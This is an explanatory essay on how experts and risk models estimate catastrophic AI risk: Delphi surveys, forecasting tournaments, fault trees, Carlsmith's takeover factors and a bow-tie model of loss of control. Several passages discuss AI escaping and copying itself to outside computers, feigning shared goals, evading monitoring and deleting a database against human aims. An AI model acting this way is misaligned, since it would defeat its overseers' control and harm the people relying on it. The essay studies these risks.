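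Each expert then privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. If the experts spoke in turn, the later ones would tend to stay close to the first number they heard (anchoring) or defer to the most senior person in the room.

The experts discuss their estimates only after each has made one individually. An auditor may know, for example, that a bank holds large transfers for a day, which an engineer had not considered. Discussion spreads such facts and exposes misunderstandings, but it also puts pressure on people to agree, so the experts revise their estimates in private afterwards. In the Delphi method, the discussion is anonymous too. The organizers circulate the group's estimates and reasons in writing, and the experts revise over several rounds.

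Finally, the managers combine the estimates, which cancels out some of the individual errors. The choice of formula can change the result a lot. If the five experts end up at 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 20 percent, the median is 1 percent and the mean is 4.7 percent. Most of the mean comes from one expert's estimate, and that expert may be the only one to have noticed a real danger or may be wrong.

This procedure treats all the experts as equally good at estimating. The mathematician Roger Cooke described a way to check this in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Before the main question, the experts answer test questions whose answers the organizer knows but they do not, such as how many payments the bank blocked last March. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. The true answer should have a 5 percent chance of being below the low figure, a 45 percent chance of being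 in each of the two intervals between the figures, and a 5 percent chance of being above the high figure.

Cooke compares these expected shares, pᵢ, with the shares of true answers that actually fell into each interval, sᵢ. For N questions, the distance between them is

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

The expert's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. Analysts look it up in a standard table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

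Suppose the auditor and the engineer each answer ten questions. One true answer falls below the auditor's low figure, five fall in her lower middle interval, four in her upper middle interval and none above her high figure. Her D is 1.5 and her score is 0.68. The engineer gives narrower ranges, and the true answers split three, two, two and three across the same four intervals. His D is 15 and his score is 0.002. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how informative the ranges are, because an expert could avoid being wrong by giving uselessly wide ranges. Even if the engineer's ranges were twice as informative, the auditor would get nearly 200 times his weight.

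Test questions can expose overconfidence, but they help most when they resemble the real question. For loss of control, an organizer could ask about unpublished test results or how many incidents a company will disclose next quarter. An expert who does well on those may still have no idea how often an escape would end in disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a study of risk models that use such estimates as inputs, lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts among the obstacles.

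### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent exercise of this kind for AI, a Delphi study. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They gave ratings and reasons in the first round, and before each of the next two rounds they saw charts of the group's answers and other experts' anonymous comments. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The published method includes no test questions like Cooke's, and the probabilities are plain averages.

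For each risk, every expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm that is hard to quantify, such as a global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, companies and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI. Under pragmatic mitigation, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

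Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table gives some of the highest figures.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | about 17% | 9% |
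| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

With pragmatic mitigation, environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) also stayed above 10 percent, and no risk fell below 5 percent. The researchers kept the description of the mitigation short to avoid steering the experts, so the experts had to imagine it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect the experts' different ideas of what governments would do.

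The category closest to loss of control is AI pursuing its own goals, which 125 of the experts listed as an area of expertise. It covers any AI system that acts against ethical standards or the goals of its designers or users, and $100 billion in losses would be enough for a catastrophe, so its figure of about 17 percent is not an estimate of irreversible loss of control. That amount scores 75 on Stix and colleagues' scale, well above the boundary of 62 for loss of control. Because the scale is logarithmic, a score of 75 is still far below human extinction. Many separate failures, each easy to contain, could also add up to $100 billion.

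The experts disagreed about what the category meant. Some argued that AI systems have no goals of their own. One replied that if a coding agent deletes a database while working through its own checklist, it is pursuing a goal that conflicts with a human one, whatever is going on inside it. A Delphi discussion should clear up this kind of misunderstanding. On that expert's reading, however, the category includes the small events that Stix and colleagues call deviations.

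### Who answered, and what they were asked

Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people found through a database and referrals, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. The other participants came through a public form and professional networks. All participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. This requirement excluded people with no background in the subject, but the most worried experts may still have been the most willing to take part.

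Even a moderate tendency for worried experts to answer a survey more often than others can change the result. Suppose half of a profession puts a risk at 20 percent and the other half puts it at 2 percent, for an average of 11 percent. If the worried half is three times as likely to answer, the survey average will be 15.5 percent.

The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists know more about their subject, but they may have chosen it because they already thought it was dangerous. The researchers acknowledge both problems and cite earlier studies in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with proven forecasting records did.

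The survey's wording probably raised the estimates too. Its severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that experts were to use the highest level when several kinds were possible. A risk could therefore reach the catastrophic level in any of ten ways, including a "global loss of privacy". In a trial of the survey, the financial threshold was $10 billion, but the researchers raised it to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage every year. An expert who added up losses over five years could still reach the new threshold from a steady $20 billion a year, without any single disaster.

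The baseline for harm was also unclear. One participant asked whether to count all harm involving AI or only harm that would not have happened without it. The difference is large for a risk such as fraud, which would be widespread even without AI.

### Whether so many high estimates can be right

If 18 independent risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be

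1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85 percent

Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation. They did not ask the experts for a combined probability, and the risks overlap. An AI-assisted cyberattack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks overlapped completely, the combined probability would equal the largest single estimate, 21.5 percent. The experts' answers are consistent with any combined probability from that figure to near certainty.

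Other forecasts give a rough check on the Delphi panel's estimates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such an event a 62 percent chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 25 percent chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16 percent by 2031. That is less than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower.

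Both results can be accurate reports of what experts believe. LEAP asked about a single event and reported medians, while the Delphi study allowed accumulated and intangible harm and reported means. A minority with very high estimates can raise a mean, and Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level. Disagreement was greater for risks without a historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. Given the differences between the studies, readers should not treat the Delphi figures as the probability of a disaster that kills a million people.

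The finding that all 24 risks stayed at or above 5 percent is even weaker. One of the 24 is the mistreatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, but the severity scale did not include harm to AI systems. The researchers left this risk out of their charts because experts had struggled to rate it. A person who is unsure how to divide points among five categories may put a few in each, which would produce a small probability of catastrophe for almost any subject.

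In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues write that most established risk frameworks would call a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is easier to accept when the catastrophe is a million deaths than when it is slowly accumulating financial losses. The researchers treat 10 percent as a convenient reference level, which some risks would cross if the scale changed slightly.

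The drop in the estimates under pragmatic mitigation may be more useful than the estimates themselves, because the same people rated both scenarios on the same scale. The estimates fell for every risk, which at least indicates that these experts do not think the harm is unavoidable. They were not asked which safeguards would achieve the reduction.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In a forecasting tournament, participants compete to make accurate predictions, and the organizers can eventually check at least some of them against what happened. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction, mainly in world politics. Participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each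 other with arguments.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves: a quarter of them gave 0.25 percent or less, and another quarter gave 12 percent or more. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize estimates of this kind in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), but they considered the tournament the most elaborate and best-run exercise on such risks.

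The gap extended beyond AI. Experts put the chance of extinction from any cause at 6 percent and superforecasters at 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the differences, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. If the groups had disagreed only because each lacked facts the other had, the discussion should have brought them closer together.

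By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of those 38 concerned AI's performance on tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
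| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters especially, but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

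Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. The typical participant could not beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which is good evidence for combining estimates, at least on questions of this kind.

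### What newer panels expect

In surveys, AI researchers have predicted earlier and earlier dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The median prediction moved from 2061 in a survey published in 2018 to 2047 in one from 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years away.

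LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, can help show how forecasts change because it surveys the same people repeatedly. It launched in November 2025 with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, nine months after they first rated it. Level 8 corresponds to the impact of electricity and level 9 to that of agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the respondents stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

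The panel's median 2026 estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast AI improves. Experts were asked whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

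The tournament's 3 percent was for extinction, so comparing it with these figures cannot show whether experts have become more worried. The new figures do show how much of the estimated risk depends on AI's future abilities, which the same kinds of people have often been too cautious in predicting.

In April and May 2026, LEAP's experts predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that the best AI model would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that most members of a biosecurity panel had expected AI to cross one capability threshold only after 2030, but a model had already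 crossed it in early 2025.

The panel's forecast about mathematics led to a larger surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports a forecast of a 60 percent chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize for each. The panel answered in August and September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, that he had found with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. If the 60 percent had been spread evenly over the period, the chance of success by that date would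 have been about 5 percent.

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group's combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

LEAP has also had trouble with wording. In one early question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two differ because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. After readers pointed out the error, the institute revised its report, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

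### The case against using these numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction risk, though not to such forecasting as research. In their view, a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine, and a probability has no authority without one. They consider three ways to justify a probability and conclude that all of them fail for extinction caused by AI.

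A forecaster can base an estimate on a reference class, a set of similar past events. Car insurers use the accident records of comparable drivers, and their estimates might change by about 20 percent if they chose a different set of drivers. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these indicates whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

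Forecasters can use a tested theory when they have no past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how impact frequency falls with size. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no theory predicts either as reliably.

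Without an incident history, risk estimates rely on judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an ordinary track record is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores 0.0001 and a forecast of one in a million scores practically zero. A single forecast on an everyday question can easily score 0.25 or more, so luck on those questions will hide such a small difference.

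Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly. The other does the same but never reports less than 1 percent, and so greatly overestimates the probability of some rare events. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes about a trillion questions to be 95 percent sure that the Brier score will identify the worse forecaster. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it takes about a hundred million.

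These numbers depend on the mix of questions, since only one in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent. A test of only rare events needs far fewer questions. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, the rule of three is enough to cast doubt on the forecasts. Organizers could write 300 such questions, but they would concern events that have a reference class, such as bank failures, earthquakes or resignations. The lack of a reference class is therefore the harder problem.

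Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher number. Future panels may also anchor on earlier panels' published medians.

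They acknowledge that there are also reasons to expect underestimation, but they find these less persuasive and set them aside because they think those who want restrictions should carry the burden of proof. They also wrote that the forecasting specialists deserved more trust than the other group. The tournament's AI results, which came out a year later, showed that both groups had underestimated technical progress, which suggests underestimation of one component of the risk. The specialists had no overall advantage on the resolved questions and did worse on those about AI.

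Even a well-founded number can mislead people unused to small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15 percent. They thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower.

### Replies to the objection

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends the use of probabilities for rare and distant events, including in policy. Hickman disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website. One of her arguments is that stating probabilities makes people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately.

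Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or effects on jobs, so the two sides agree that intermediate questions are worth scoring. These questions are most useful when people who disagree about the long-term risk also disagree about what will happen soon. Suppose one group gives a 40 percent chance that an AI agent will copy itself to outside computers and survive there for a month by the end of 2028, and another group gives 2 percent. An observer who initially trusted the groups equally should favor the first by 20 to 1 if this happens, and the second by about 1.6 to 1 if it doesn't.

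Good questions of this kind are hard to find. A follow-up to the tournament traced many of the disagreements to broader views about the world, not just AI, and a test result in 2028 may not change those views. The outcome also has to be clear enough to score. In June 2026, LEAP's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because the models were already public.

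Another reply is that people who refuse to give a probability still act on one. Suppose the invoice company could buy a monitor for $20,000 a year that would reliably prevent a $2 million loss. If the managers decline because nobody can estimate how likely the loss is, they are acting as if its probability were below 1 percent a year. They would have to defend that figure if they wrote it down.

This argument counts against the idea that leaving out the number is neutral, but it does not make the written figure more accurate. It also overstates what a decision reveals, since the managers may doubt that the monitor works or have a more urgent use for the money. Aryeh Englander made a similar point in a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay. He wrote that if the forecasts are too unreliable to show that the risk is high, they are also too unreliable to show that it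 is low, so nobody can be confident that restricting AI would be a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, but they also defend that position on other grounds.

Another reader pointed out that even a perfect forecast can mislead, because the probability of a disaster depends on how people would respond to the danger. An asteroid disaster is less likely if people would deflect the asteroid, but they still need to deflect it. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low probability of an AI catastrophe because they expect governments to act in time. Some LEAP panelists reasoned this way, expecting smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before a larger one. The Delphi study used two scenarios to try to separate the danger from the response to it, though a forecaster still has to imagine a world in which nobody responds to new warnings.

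### What short-range accuracy shows about rare events

The experts in the 2022 tournament gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results, and a much higher probability to extinction. The AI results alone may not be enough to conclude that the experts are probably right about extinction too.

The test results favor the experts, who gave each of the four outcomes about 2 to 4 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence if the outcomes were independent. But all four happened largely because language models improved quickly, and if they count as a single surprise, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

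A forecast of extinction from AI multiplies the probability that someone builds a sufficiently capable AI by the probability that such an AI would cause extinction. Rapid AI progress is evidence about only the first probability. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20 percent chance that someone will build such an AI this century, but one thinks it would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 20 percent. Their overall estimates are 0.2 and 4 percent. If rapid progress convinces both that the AI is certain to be built, their estimates rise fivefold, to 1 and 20 percent, and still differ by a factor of 20.

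The Forecasting Research Institute sorted the tournament's participants by their accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and compared their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones. Policymakers therefore have no way to tell whose extinction estimates deserve trust, as Narayanan and Kapoor had argued, but they also have no reason to dismiss the worried forecasters as poor ones. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, so the analysis could have missed a link that exists only for AI forecasts.

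More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he has, that would again favor the experts on how fast AI improves, but the two groups could still disagree about what such an AI would do.

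## Models that break an unprecedented event into steps

A risk model describes the steps that lead to a harm and gives each one a probability, whereas a single forecast of extinction combines them all. Even if the whole event has never happened, some of its steps may have happened often enough for researchers to measure their frequency.

### Fault trees and event trees

The best-known early example is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Jackson and colleagues describe it as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. No US commercial power reactor had yet had a serious accident, so the team, led by MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen, had no meltdowns to count, but it had records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies failed.

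An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches forward at each safeguard, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safeguard and works backward to the smaller failures that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If any one failure is enough, and the failures are independent, the probability is

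1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

which is close to the plain sum when the probabilities are small.

Take a simple plant with invented numbers. A cooling pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. The emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. Both pumps run on the same power supply, which fails once in 1,000 attempts. The fault tree gives the chance that emergency cooling fails:

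0.001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0011

The event tree multiplies this by the frequency of burst pipes, which gives about one meltdown in 900,000 reactor-years. The shared power supply accounts for ten elevenths of the risk. An analyst who overlooked it would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11 and might advise the owner to buy a third pump, which would barely reduce the risk.

The Reactor Safety Study estimated that a core melt would occur about once in 20,000 reactor-years. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the use of fault and event trees but found that the study had greatly understated its margin of error. The group could not tell whether the estimate was too high or too low. The accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979.

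US commercial reactors had run for very roughly 500 reactor-years before the Three Mile Island accident. At the study's rate, the chance of a core melt that early was about 2.5 percent, which is surprising but not impossible. The reactors have now run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without a second core melt, and the same rate gives about an 18 percent chance of at least one core melt in 4,000 reactor-years. One accident therefore can't show whether the estimate was right, especially as plant owners made many safety changes afterwards. The study's account of how accidents begin held up better. It found that small leaks and operator errors mattered more than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on, and Three Mile Island combined a small leak with operator error.

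After the Space Shuttle Challenger was lost in 1986, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the investigating commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was 39 percent under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers'. The flight record was enough to settle the dispute so clearly only because the true risk was high. If the choice had been between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, 135 safe flights would have been consistent with both.

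These records justify caution about models that nobody can check against accidents. Analysts may use such a model to find a system's weak points and still be badly wrong about how often the system will fail, and the model's margin of error is probably too narrow. Classical risk assessment also assumes that analysts can list the ways a system might fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that this assumption suits a cooling system better than a language model in open-ended use.

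### Carlsmith's six factors

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke an AI takeover into six steps. He considered AI systems that outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand the strategic value of power. Each probability in the table assumes all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% |
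| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

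The product is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percent. All six numbers are Carlsmith's own judgments. In 2022 he added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

The steps make it easier to see where two people disagree. Someone who accepts four of the factors but raises both 40 percent figures to 70 percent gets 15.7 percent, while someone who lowers both to 10 percent gets 0.3 percent. The first result is 49 times the second, and no incident record or test can yet rule out either pair of numbers.

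Adding steps can also lower the estimate even when they add no information, because people are often reluctant to call anything nearly certain. If someone gives every step 80 percent, a model with six steps yields 26 percent and one with twelve yields 7 percent. Carlsmith's chain also describes only one broad route to catastrophe, and any other route would add to the total.

### Averages and correlated steps

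Carlsmith gave a single probability for each step, which left out any uncertainty he had about that probability. *Dissolving AI Risk*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replaced these with ranges. Most combinations of values from the ranges gave a risk well below the average, because a few very dangerous combinations pulled the average up. The essay argued that the lower, more typical risk was a better guide to the world people probably live in.

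A small version of the calculation shows why. It keeps four of Carlsmith's factors as they are and gives each of the two 40 percent factors an equal chance of being 70 percent or 10 percent.

| The two uncertain factors | Chance if they vary independently | Chance if they always move together | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 70% | 25% | 50% | 15.7% |
| One 70%, the other 10% | 50% | 0% | 2.2% |
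| Both 10% | 25% | 50% | 0.3% |

If the factors vary independently, the average risk is still 5.1 percent, but the median falls to 2.2 percent. A government that must act before learning which row describes its world faces the average risk. The median describes a typical world and becomes relevant if research can identify the dangerous cases before anyone has to decide. Reporting only the median would make the risk look less than half as large, even though no one had learned anything new.

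If the two factors always move together, the average rises to 8 percent, even though each factor still averages 40 percent. This seems closer to reality, because if safe AI turns out to be very hard to build, correcting an AI that has started to seek power will probably be hard too.

Carlsmith's method can account for such links in principle, since each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. But an estimator who assumes that five unlikely things have happened must also work out what else would then be true. Estimators can easily slip back into judging each step as it looks today, which usually makes the product of the probabilities too small.

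The problem is worse in risk models with more factors. Jackson and colleagues count ten pairs that might be correlated in a model with five factors, and 45 in a model with ten. Most current models assume the factors are uncorrelated. This is rarely justified for AI, because a system that gets better at writing malicious software will probably also get better at avoiding detection.

### SaferAI's method

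SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published a more detailed method in December 2025. One of its papers, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), argues that a capability test score is an input to a risk model and cannot replace the model's result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives six steps for turning such scores into an estimate of harm.

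1. **Choose scenarios.** Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks this can produce 560 combinations, so they drop the unrealistic ones, remove near duplicates and favor attacks that have been common or that AI should make easier.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. An attempt succeeds only if every necessary step succeeds.
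3. **Estimate the risk without AI.** This baseline comes from crime statistics, security companies' data, past cases and expert review.
4. **Choose indicators of AI's ability.** The cyberattack models use two sets of test tasks.
5. **Estimate AI's effect.** Experts judge how each factor would change if AI could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from one expert's range and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this for all the experts gives a range of results.

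The second step matters because small changes multiply. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 percent succeed and each success costs $400,000. The yearly damage is

50 × 20 × 0.05 × $400,000 = $20 million

If AI raises the number of groups to 60, attempts to 30, the success rate to 7 percent and the damage to $450,000, the total nearly triples to $56.7 million, even though no factor rises by more than half. The higher success rate alone would bring the total to $28 million, so a test that measured only the success rate would miss most of the increase.

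*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. It grades attackers from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing and business email fraud |
| 2 | Data theft using purchased passwords; stealing access to networks through phishing and malicious software |
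| 3 | Flooding a service with traffic; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| 5 | Espionage against government and defense targets |

The team paired small and large targets to test whether AI would let the same attackers take on better-defended victims. They divided attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that groups attackers' actions under 14 goals, such as getting into a network or stealing data from it.

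The indicators were Cybench, with 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench, with 40 real software flaws. For each factor, the experts considered test tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they imagined an AI that could solve it nine times out of ten but usually failed at harder ones, and estimated what criminals with full access to that AI could do. This links risk to test scores in advance, so analysts can look up the estimate for a new AI model as soon as they have its scores.

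The link is weakest where the tests least resemble the crime. Phishing, for example, depends on the ability to deceive people, but neither set of tasks measures that ability, so the experts had to infer it from skill at hacking.

Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one of the nine scenarios, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Because this can take a month of part-time work per scenario, the team also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the humans'. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts often predicted a much smaller effect from AI, and they were less uncertain than the humans. Using them makes the method more practical, but it may lower the estimates. It may also make the margin of error too narrow, which is the fault Lewis's group found in the reactor study.

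In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled risk with the best AI available in 2025 was higher than the baseline. It was higher still with an AI that could solve all the test tasks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse, and all four factors contributed to the increase in risk. Murray and colleagues advised against using the exact numbers to make decisions. Comparisons between the estimates are more useful, since they can show a defender which step of an attack AI makes easiest.

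### Why loss of control has no baseline

Criminals attacked computers long before they had useful AI, so SaferAI's analysts could start from known attacks and losses and estimate only how much AI changes them. If they get the baseline right but overestimate AI's effect by a factor of two, their final estimate will be twice as high as it should be.

A baseline also gives reviewers something to compare the numbers with. In one check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities that a cybersecurity expert was reviewing, and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but the result suggests that someone who knows the field can recognize a bad number, which nobody has the experience to do for an AI takeover.

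Without AI, the risk of losing control of AI is zero, so an analyst has no earlier figure to adjust and has to estimate the whole risk directly. This requires estimates of how many agents would try to escape, how often each would try, how many attempts would succeed and how much damage would follow. Tests and the incidents of 2026 offer some evidence about attempts, but almost none about how often an escape would end in disaster.

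Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline works differently for loss of control, but they expect their method to apply because loss of control also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. This is a good reason to think that analysts can draw the diagram, but it doesn't show that they can fill it with numbers. Even the diagram would take more work than for cyberattacks, because loss of control has no catalog like MITRE ATT&CK.

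The baseline for cyberattacks is also temporary. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks without AI to become scarce as criminals come to use AI routinely. Analysts may then have to measure AI's effect in experiments that compare people with and without access to it.

### A bow-tie model of loss of control

A model from June 2026 is meant to estimate, without a baseline, the probability that humans lose control of an advanced AI that can pursue its own strategy. It covers the years up to 2070. The model uses a bow-tie diagram, with a fault tree of causes on the left, the loss of control in the middle and an event tree of consequences on the right.

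The fault tree has six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. One threat is an AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. The model gives this a 20 percent chance of arising. It gives a 60 percent chance that training the AI to accept correction will fail, 50 percent that monitoring will fail and 45 percent that other alignment techniques will fail. This threat therefore contributes

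0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027

or 2.7 percentage points. The six threats add up to about 12.4 percent. When a simulation varied the inputs at random, the median was 12.8 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11.3 to 14.4 percent.

That interval is much too narrow. The simulation varied the inputs independently, so high values for some canceled out low values for others. The total would be 4.3 percent with every input at the low end of its stated range and 30 percent with every input at the high end. The inputs could easily be wrong in the same direction, since the same alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the six threats.

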